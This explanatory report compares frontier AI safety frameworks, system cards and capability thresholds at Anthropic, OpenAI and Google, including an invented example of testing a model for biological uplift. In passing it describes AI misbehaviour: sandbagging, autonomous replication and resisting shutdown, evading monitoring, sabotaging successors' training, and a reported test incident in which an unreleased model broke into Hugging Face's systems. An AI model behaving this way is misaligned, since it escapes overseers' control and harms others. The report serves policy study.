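# Safety evaluation of frontier AI models: what system cards and preparedness frameworks require and how they compare

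## What safety frameworks and system cards are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that build these models publish two kinds of document about severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A safety framework states in advance which dangerous capabilities the company will test for, at what level of capability it will act, and how. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the company's test results and the protections it added. Both began as voluntary practices, but California and the European Union now require parts of them from the largest developers.

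Each company has its own name for its framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework (PF), and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Names for the system card vary less, though Google calls its version a model card.

Most of the important parts of a framework are promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability levels for each, High and Critical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collected the key passages of this and other frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the OpenAI passages, the company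 promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Critical is for new kinds of threats, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards even during development.

A system card reports whether a model met the conditions that trigger commitments in the company's safety framework and, if so, what the company did. The card's test scores mean little unless a framework attaches consequences to them. Outsiders need the cards to know whether a company has ever had to keep its commitments.

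### An invented example

Suppose a company called Halden has just trained a model called H4. Halden's framework lists biological weapons as a threat domain, a class of severe harm that the company tests for. The framework also sets a capability threshold for this domain, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. H4 would cross it if it could give someone with an undergraduate biology degree significant help in making and releasing a known pathogen. Halden has promised not to release any model that crosses the threshold without those safeguards.

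Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting students try to make a pathogen, so Halden's staff use two substitute tests. The first is a set of 200 questions about what goes wrong in virology experiments. Practising virologists average 45 percent, and Halden committed in writing beforehand to treating a score above 50 percent as a warning. That score is an indicative threshold, meaning that crossing it is a sign, but not proof, that the model may have reached the real threshold. The second test is a trial of uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do a harmful task compared with what they could do without it. Forty biology students plan a harmless experiment of similar difficulty, half of them with H4 and half with only a search engine, and experts grade the plans without knowing which ones were made with H4.

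The staff also try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They test a helpful-only model, a version of H4 trained not to refuse, because a refusal would not show whether H4 could have answered. They give this version search tools and several attempts at each question.

H4 scores 58 percent, and the students who use it make about half as many serious errors as the others. Turning a good plan into a working weapon would still take much more work, but Halden's staff conclude that they cannot rule out the dangerous capability, so they treat the threshold as crossed.

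The "then" now applies, so Halden adds safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from a capability. It trains H4 to refuse dangerous biology questions and sets up a second model to block conversations that get through anyway. It also tightens security around H4's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who had them could run H4 without the other protections. Outside testers spend two weeks attacking the blocking system and find one way past it, which Halden closes. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. Halden's chief executive and head of safety judge it low enough and approve the release. On the same day, Halden publishes a system card with the scores, the conclusion about the threshold, the safeguards and the testers' results.

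If the score had been 30 percent and the two groups of students had not differed, Halden would have released the model with ordinary safeguards and a card with less to report. If the testers had kept getting past the safeguards, Halden would have had to delay. The public might then have seen no card, because companies publish cards with releases, so a framework's most important effects can leave little public record. Companies do sometimes disclose risks before a release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

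### Origins

The card is the older of the two documents. In 2019 *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a short sheet to each machine-learning model, giving its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. Its examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of abusive comments, and it did not discuss catastrophic risks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, discussed the help the model might give to weapons makers and hackers, and described an outside test of whether it could copy itself and acquire resources.

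The team behind that test, ARC Evals, later became METR, and it also worked out the idea of the framework. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the team proposed that a developer should state what level of capability its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on. A good policy would have five parts:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue;
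- protections, meaning the measures needed to contain the risk up to those limits;
- evaluation, meaning procedures that catch warning signs in time;
- response, meaning readiness to pause if the protections fall behind;
- accountability, meaning ways for others to check that the developer does all this.

METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule under which development continues unless dangerous capabilities appear. The argument depends on tests that reliably give early warning, and METR conceded that the science of such tests was very new.

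METR also worried that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It therefore proposed an exception under which a developer could continue scaling if it had exhausted every other way of preventing the danger from its rivals, and if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The same concern was Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. METR added that it did not intend these voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

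Anthropic, which had been in the discussion from early on, published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Under this commitment, Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever their capabilities outpaced its ability to comply with the required safety procedures. The company grouped those procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its first FSF in May 2024.

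### The Seoul commitments and who publishes a framework

Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks of their own. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) follows METR's outline fairly closely. Each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep risks below them, and publish the result before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A company that could not keep the risk below its thresholds would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, and they let companies withhold details that would increase risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also joined just before the French summit (MLex, 2025).

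That makes twenty signatories. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, all from signatories. Its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accounts for the other eight signatories.

| Status | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed and published a framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Magic (all US-owned); Cohere (Canada); Naver (South Korea); G42 (United Arab Emirates) |
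| Signed and published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing governance practices); Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Signed, no framework | Mistral (France); Zhipu, now called Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI (China); Inflection (US); Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) |
| Did not sign, no framework | DeepSeek and Alibaba (China) |

The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published a framework, and the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged Mistral to publish one too. None of the twelve companies that have published a framework is based in the European Union.

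A company without a framework may still do safety work. The institute credited Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with safety work at two levels of the company. But outsiders have no stated standard to hold these companies to. China does have a public example of safety testing from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed frontier risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

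### What the frameworks have in common

METR also went through the twelve frameworks looking for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
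| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The low figure for elicitation is probably the most worrying. If a company does not try hard to bring out what its model can do, it may never find that the model has crossed a threshold, and then none of the other promises take effect.

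The counts are a rough guide to quality. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) have all nine elements, but that doesn't mean their policies are equally good, because a firm promise and a loose one count the same. For example, METR counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, though xAI described them as thresholds it "may utilize". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure quality instead in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the same number of frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Those scores depend on how the team chose and weighted the criteria.

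Reading a company's policies cannot establish whether the company follows them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answers. By the following summer, the institute had found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

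The counts also go out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which Anthropic has since replaced with a policy that contains fewer unconditional promises.

### Four documents that are easy to confuse

Frameworks and system cards now have two close relatives, the Risk Report and the legal compliance framework.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the company will test for, and what it will do about the results | Once, with revisions |
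| System card | Tests, safeguards and known problems of one model | With the model's release |
| Risk Report | The overall risk from all of a company's deployed models | Every three to six months, at Anthropic |
| Legal compliance framework | How the company meets its legal duties on severe risks | When a law requires it, with revisions |

Anthropic created the Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report covers every model the company offers to the public, along with internal-only models that add significantly to certain risks. Anthropic acknowledges that these reports overlap heavily with its system cards, but a Risk Report must give an overall verdict, including on whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Readers can find a particular Claude model's results on a virology test in its system card, and Anthropic's view of how much danger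 its models pose together in the latest Risk Report.

Compliance frameworks are harder to tell apart from safety frameworks, because they cover many of the same dangers in similar language. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for a Californian law that took effect in January 2026, and it keeps the RSP as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the same purpose for Californian law and for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. When it came out in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Microsoft also has a Frontier Governance Framework, but it is the company's main safety framework. The EU code uses different terms, "safety and security framework" and "model report". A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research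 organisation FAR.AI, described model reports as "basically system cards" that companies send to the EU's AI Office.

Whether a promise is legally binding depends on which of these documents it appears in. California law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, whereas Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and can revise it with the approval of its own board.

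## Choosing which dangers to test for

A framework's commitments apply only to the dangers the company includes in it, so a model can become very good at causing a danger that was left out without triggering any of them. Companies usually start with threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, including who would cause it, what help they would need and what would follow. Each company then decides which threat models are serious enough to include. OpenAI uses a checklist, while Google and Anthropic rely on more general descriptions of what worries them.

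### OpenAI's five criteria

The checklist dates from April 2025, when OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, drawing partly on Meta's. A danger becomes a Tracked Category if it meets all five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
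- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, at least not at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people suffer the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

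OpenAI measures Tracked Categories for every deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance. A danger that does not meet the checklist's criteria can still become a Research Category. OpenAI then works on threat models and tests for it but sets no High or Critical level. The checklist leaves much to OpenAI's judgement in hard cases.

In autonomous replication, a model copies itself, resists shutdown and finds the money to keep running. The danger looks plausible in OpenAI's sense, because it is easy to describe a path from there to severe harm. OpenAI nevertheless made it a Research Category because the threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI evidently requires more than a path that someone can describe, but it does not state how much more.

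The danger from nuclear weapons is clearly severe but hard to measure. Much of the knowledge needed to build them is secret, and OpenAI argues that outsiders cannot fully study the problem without access to classified information. It also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. For these reasons, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories in 2025. The reasoning is fair as far as testing goes, but it means that OpenAI can move a danger there because it cannot measure it, however large the danger is. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and it tests those refusals.

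Chemical weapons are a borderline case under the severity criterion. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than twenty people, and a chemical attack that killed thousands would be much harder to carry out. OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category, but it considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. A model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology could therefore receive too low a rating.

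Criminals and governments were breaking into computers long before 2021, so cyberattacks pass the net-new criterion only because of its wording about scale, cost and attacker. That wording makes sense, because a small gang with the abilities of an intelligence agency would be new. But AI makes almost every harmful activity cheaper, so the criterion probably rules out very little. The fixed date matters more, because if OpenAI instead compared each model with the AI tools of the year before, every step might look small. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar baseline, a world without generative AI, and for novel weapons Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023.

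AI self-improvement differs most from the other dangers on the list, because faster research does not injure anyone by itself. OpenAI argues that a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and potentially irremediable, since new capabilities could arrive faster than the company could learn to oversee them. It also describes the consequences as "hard-to-predict", which fits poorly with the requirement for an identifiable path to severe harm. Including self-improvement still seems right, because a company that waited for a precise account of the harm might get one too late. But the same argument would apply to autonomous replication, which OpenAI left off the list because the threat model was immature.

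The checklist may not last much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had the same three Tracked Categories.

### How Google and Anthropic choose

Google picks the areas where it thinks future models are most likely to cause serious harm, based on its own lists of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research, without using a checklist. For each area, it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. That set becomes a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's main kind of threshold. This method ties each threshold closely to a danger, but it doesn't show outsiders why Google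 left other dangers out.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a table of four thresholds and no general rule for adding a fifth. Anthropic wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Its reasons for choosing which dangers to test for should appear in its Risk Reports, which must each cover at least the dangers in the table and give the criteria Anthropic used to choose its threat models.

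These methods produce lists that overlap a good deal. The table also includes OpenAI's legal compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF).

| Danger | OpenAI's PF | OpenAI's FGF | Google's FSF 3.1 | Anthropic's RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Two rows, for known and for novel weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Yes, but threat models still in development | Yes | No row |
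| Cyberattack | Tracked | Yes | Yes | No row |
| Manipulation | No | Exploratory | Exploratory | No row |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of "loss of control" | Part of "ML R&D and misalignment" | Part of "automated R&D in key domains" |
| AI that escapes human control | Research only, in several pieces | "Loss of control", mostly exploratory | Part of "ML R&D and misalignment" | "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" |

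Four other American developers chose from much the same dangers in the versions of their frameworks that METR compared in December 2025. Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Amazon and Microsoft both covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Amazon also covered automated AI research, and Microsoft also covered advanced autonomy. xAI divided its framework between malicious use and loss of control.

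The companies differ most in how they categorize the dangers that come from the AI itself. Google used to have a separate, exploratory domain for misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In April 2026 it merged this domain with machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), and it now treats the two as stages of one problem. Misalignment starts to matter when a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control. It could become severe once models greatly accelerate or take over AI research.

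Anthropic's row on misalignment depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act independently and covertly, so the same model might not qualify without that access. For now, Anthropic expects these to be mainly systems inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about those successors' safety.

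Anthropic's row on automated research is also broader than its counterparts at OpenAI and Google. It covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power; Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics and weapons development. In practice, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess. It also argues that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

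### Two gaps in the lists

The most surprising gap is that the RSP leaves out cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and has safeguards against their misuse. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission in the policy, but it does say that the RSP is not meant to be comprehensive and that other documents deal with other risks. One possible reason is that Anthropic doubts whether cyberattacks could be catastrophic in its demanding sense of the word.

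The RSP has no cyber threshold. An internal model that stood out only for its hacking would not have to appear in a Risk Report, unless Anthropic decided that the hacking also made sabotage or automated research much riskier. At OpenAI, by contrast, cyber has become the most consequential category. OpenAI slowed the scaling of its models in the summer of 2026, partly because Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber. Anthropic could decide to slow down for a similar reason, but it has published no cyber threshold that outsiders could hold it to.

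Loss of control is the other gap, and OpenAI's two documents handle it differently. The FGF has a single category for situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The PF has no such category and instead covers the same danger under AI self-improvement and four Research Categories: autonomous replication, acting for long periods without human direction, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests).

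*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that reached High for self-improvement alone would need better security against theft, but the framework's main table does not require safeguards against the model itself. The Research Categories partly fill this gap. If OpenAI finds that a model can carry out a long attack unaided, and the model is already High in any Tracked Category, staff must write a report on safeguards against misalignment.

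### How large a harm must be

OpenAI's two documents also set different thresholds for severity. The PF's threshold, given in its checklist, is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FGF includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the PF's threshold is 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for money.

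Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no figures. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it is more specific, describing consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Google distinguishes "severe" harm from a lesser "significant" harm but puts no number on either, so it is impossible to say which category a given event would fall into.

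On a plain reading of the other three definitions, some invented events would divide up like this:

| Event | Large enough for the FGF? | For the PF? | For the RSP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack kills 300 people | Yes | No | No |
| One cyberattack does $20 billion of damage | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A known pathogen kills 5,000 people | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Thousands of small AI-run frauds cost $300 billion in total | Not by the single-incident figure | Yes | Doubtful |
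| A new pathogen causes a pandemic worse than COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nearly every terrorist attack that has killed more than 50 people has killed fewer than 2,000. The fraud row shows that the FGF's definition is not simply a looser version of the PF's, because many small losses can add up to an enormous total without any single incident reaching $1 billion.

These differences matter less in a domain a company already tracks. Safeguards that stop someone from making a pathogen that could kill thousands will usually stop them from making a weaker one too. The differences matter more for a kind of harm that is rarely very large at any one time, because a high bar can keep the whole domain out of the framework. OpenAI says its high bar lets it give the worst risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

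In April 2026 Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and cover significant but not severe harm. It has set one TCL for CBRN weapons and one for misalignment, but none yet for cyberattack or manipulation.

### The dispute over persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

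OpenAI gives two main reasons in the framework itself. Persuasion does not fit the new criteria, and many of the problems around it need solutions at the level of society, such as standards and laws for labelling AI-made content. OpenAI says it also addresses persuasion outside the framework by forbidding the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and studying how its models affect users emotionally.

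OpenAI does not go through the criteria one by one, but persuasion fairly clearly falls short on severity and speed. Propaganda tends to work slowly and alongside many other causes, so it is hard to attribute thousands of deaths to it, and people can often respond before the damage becomes permanent. Persuasion fits other criteria better. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, probably more easily than they can test for help with a nuclear weapon, and cheap, personal persuasion on a huge scale would be net new in the same way that cheap hacking is.

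Critics saw the change as a retreat. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, starting with persuasion. One reason for suspicion is that OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed the persuasion category, so outsiders could not tell whether it had chosen the criteria first. Persuasion can also be a step towards harms that OpenAI does track. A model that talks an employee into handing over a password has carried out part of a cyberattack, and OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy includes such tricks.

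Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework as a domain with its own CCL in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision. Google shares some of OpenAI's doubts. It calls the level exploratory and the research "nascent", and it notes that the harm would come more slowly than in other domains and that society has workable defences. It concluded that these were reasons for lighter security requirements, but still included the domain. Google therefore has to assess new frontier models for manipulation before their first general release, which OpenAI's PF does not require.

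The two companies also mean somewhat different things by manipulation. Google's level concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour during their interactions with it. A campaign that used a model to write thousands of fake social media posts might not count, because the readers would never deal with the model directly. OpenAI's FGF, which brought manipulation back into an OpenAI framework in May 2026, centres its definition on such campaigns. In it, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because the danger depends on who runs the campaign and how far it spreads, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. The argument is less convincing for a model that is unusually good at changing minds in conversation, because a company could discover that ability before release.

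OpenAI could also have taken a middle course in 2025 by making persuasion a Research Category. It had just created these categories for capabilities that fail the checklist but might still contribute to severe harm, and it put nuclear weapons there. This would have committed OpenAI to developing threat models and tests for persuasion without setting a threshold. A year later, OpenAI said in the FGF that it was still "in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation.

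## Setting the capability thresholds

Once a company has decided to test for a danger, it has to say how capable a model must be before extra precautions become necessary. Halden, the invented company, drew the line at significant help for someone with an undergraduate biology degree in making and releasing a known pathogen. That sounds precise, but two careful people could apply it to the same model and disagree. A usable threshold has five parts:

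- **Actor:** whom the model helps, or whether it acts alone.
- **Task:** what the actor does with the help.
- **Baseline:** what the actor could have done without the model.
- **Degree of help:** how far beyond the baseline the actor must get.
- **Harm:** what could follow.

Halden's threshold doesn't specify a baseline or a harm. To see why the baseline matters, suppose that out of 100 biology graduates, two would succeed at the task with a search engine, four with a chatbot from 2023, and six with Halden's model H4. H4's success rate is three times the search engine's but only one and a half times the chatbot's. If "significant" means at least a doubling, H4 crosses the threshold when the baseline is the search engine but not when it is the chatbot.

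Few of the real thresholds state all five parts clearly. The ones for biological and chemical weapons come closest.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold that a model can cross by helping with weapons that already exist. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives these weapons a separate row, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers them at its High level, and Google covers them with a Critical Capability Level.

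| Part | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, High | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic background in a relevant field | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Task | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Reference scenarios", which the FSF does not describe |
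| Baseline | Not stated | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Degree of help | Significant | "Meaningful", and enough to make the task possible | Enough to add expected harm |
| Harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | More frequent terrorist attacks with known agents | "Severe", with no figure |

Anthropic and OpenAI base their thresholds on nearly the same kind of person but on different tasks. Suppose a model can help a student produce a dangerous bacterium but not spread it. On a plain reading, that model has reached OpenAI's High level but not Anthropic's threshold, which includes using the weapon.

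Google describes its actors by their resources, not their skill, so it is unclear where a rich amateur or a poor virologist would fall. Google also doesn't explain whether "severe scale" applies to the size of a possible harm or to the expected harm, which is the harm's size multiplied by its probability. For example, a model that adds a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people adds ten expected deaths, which may not count as severe even though the attack surely would.

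Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most complete of the three frameworks' because it specifies an actor, a task, a baseline and a level of harm. The actor is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, trying to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish. At the baseline, with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for that specialist and the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

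Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. Its February version covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support, and it set the level of harm "far beyond" COVID-19. The revision lowered the level of harm but required the model to provide more help. A model that saved such a team months of work without replacing a specialist might have met the old condition for help but would not meet the new one. The new wording is easier to test, at least in principle, because evaluators can compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist.

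A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to those on the US health authorities' list of the most dangerous agents. The second is by completing the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. The second route covers regulated agents as well as new ones, so a model could reach Critical without creating a new threat. The first route assumes that the user is already an expert, so a model useful only to the world's best virologists might reach Critical while staying below Anthropic's threshold, which concerns teams that lack such people.

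Google has no separate level for novel agents. They fall under its general level, but only if the actors have low to medium resources, and Google does not define "medium".

The baseline year also affects how evaluators set up the comparison group. They can imitate OpenAI's 2021 baseline by giving the group a search engine with its AI features turned off, and Anthropic's 2023 baseline by giving it an old chatbot. Help that a chatbot already gave in 2023 counts towards OpenAI's High level but not towards Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Neither OpenAI's Critical level nor Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has a stated baseline, so evaluators have to choose one.

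### Cyberattack

OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly describe what a model can do by itself. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers do not yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI does not define words such as "reasonably", "many" and "hardened", though the thresholds depend heavily on them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical commentary on the 2025 revision, expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds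 in general and singles out the ones for cyber.

The difference between a strict and a loose reading mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the threshold as the ability to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is a weaker condition than "without human intervention", because a person could still choose the targets or help the model when it gets stuck. The description also omits the requirement that the model find flaws "of all severity levels". This looser reading was more cautious because it makes a model reach the threshold sooner, but a company could also read a threshold loosely to keep a model below it.

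OpenAI's legal compliance framework, the FGF, has three tiers for cyber. A Tier 1 model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to attackers who use known methods. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the PF's wording for High and Critical, but Tier 2 also names "small organizations" as recipients of substantial uplift.

This repetition is odd, because OpenAI covers much smaller harms in the FGF than in the PF, and an attack with known methods can easily do enough harm to fall under the FGF. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost companies around $10 billion and spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. A model that helped with such an attack might reach only Tier 1. OpenAI's definition of severe harm affects which dangers it considers but seems to have had little effect on where it set the tiers.

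Google has one cyber level, for a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. The threshold doesn't specify who the attacker is, and it is nearly circular because "enough help" means whatever would produce that harm. Its one advantage over OpenAI's wording is that it doesn't depend on a particular technique. If the worst attacks turned out to rely on tricking employees rather than on zero-days, Google would not have to rewrite its threshold.

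Anthropic has no cyber row, so there is nothing to compare.

### Levels below the critical ones

Google's TCL for CBRN weapons covers the same actors and scenarios as the CCL and differs only in the size of the harm, which is "significant" instead of "severe". When a model reaches the TCL, Google must assess the risk and reduce it in proportion to the smaller harm. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at the research institute GovAI welcomes the new levels and recommends that other companies consider them, but criticises Google for not explaining how "significant" and "severe" differ in practice.

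A TCL marks a level of danger that needs a response in its own right, whereas an alert threshold signals that a model may reach a CCL before Google's next full assessment. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below each CCL and can move them if progress speeds up or the model turns out to be further from danger than it seemed.

Google's other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its own situation, and get round basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out" it significantly undermining human control. This puts the burden on Google to show that its model is safe in this respect, whereas OpenAI's High level for biology applies if a model can help a novice. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is similar to Google's because it applies once serious sabotage is plausible.

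That seems the right approach to a danger that a model might conceal, but it also makes the threshold depend on how much reassurance the company wants. The GovAI post calls Google's definition "notably vague" and points out that Google has not made clear which tests would determine whether a model meets it.

The FGF is a little more concrete. A model is in Tier 2 for loss of control if it has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection by a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

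High is the lowest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels, which the company dropped in 2025. Criticizing OpenAI's decision on persuasion, thezvi argued that a company needs to be "tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems".

An incident in the summer of 2026 gives this argument some support. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model, and that its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A lower threshold might have given OpenAI a reason to start monitoring earlier, but it would not have helped if the company's tests had underestimated the model at that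 level too.

### AI research

For AI research, the actor is usually the company itself, and the thresholds measure three different things: how much a model helps researchers, whether it can replace them, and how fast AI progresses as a result.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
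| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | Have already made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Google's own teams |
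| Anthropic, substitution | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Anthropic's own staff |
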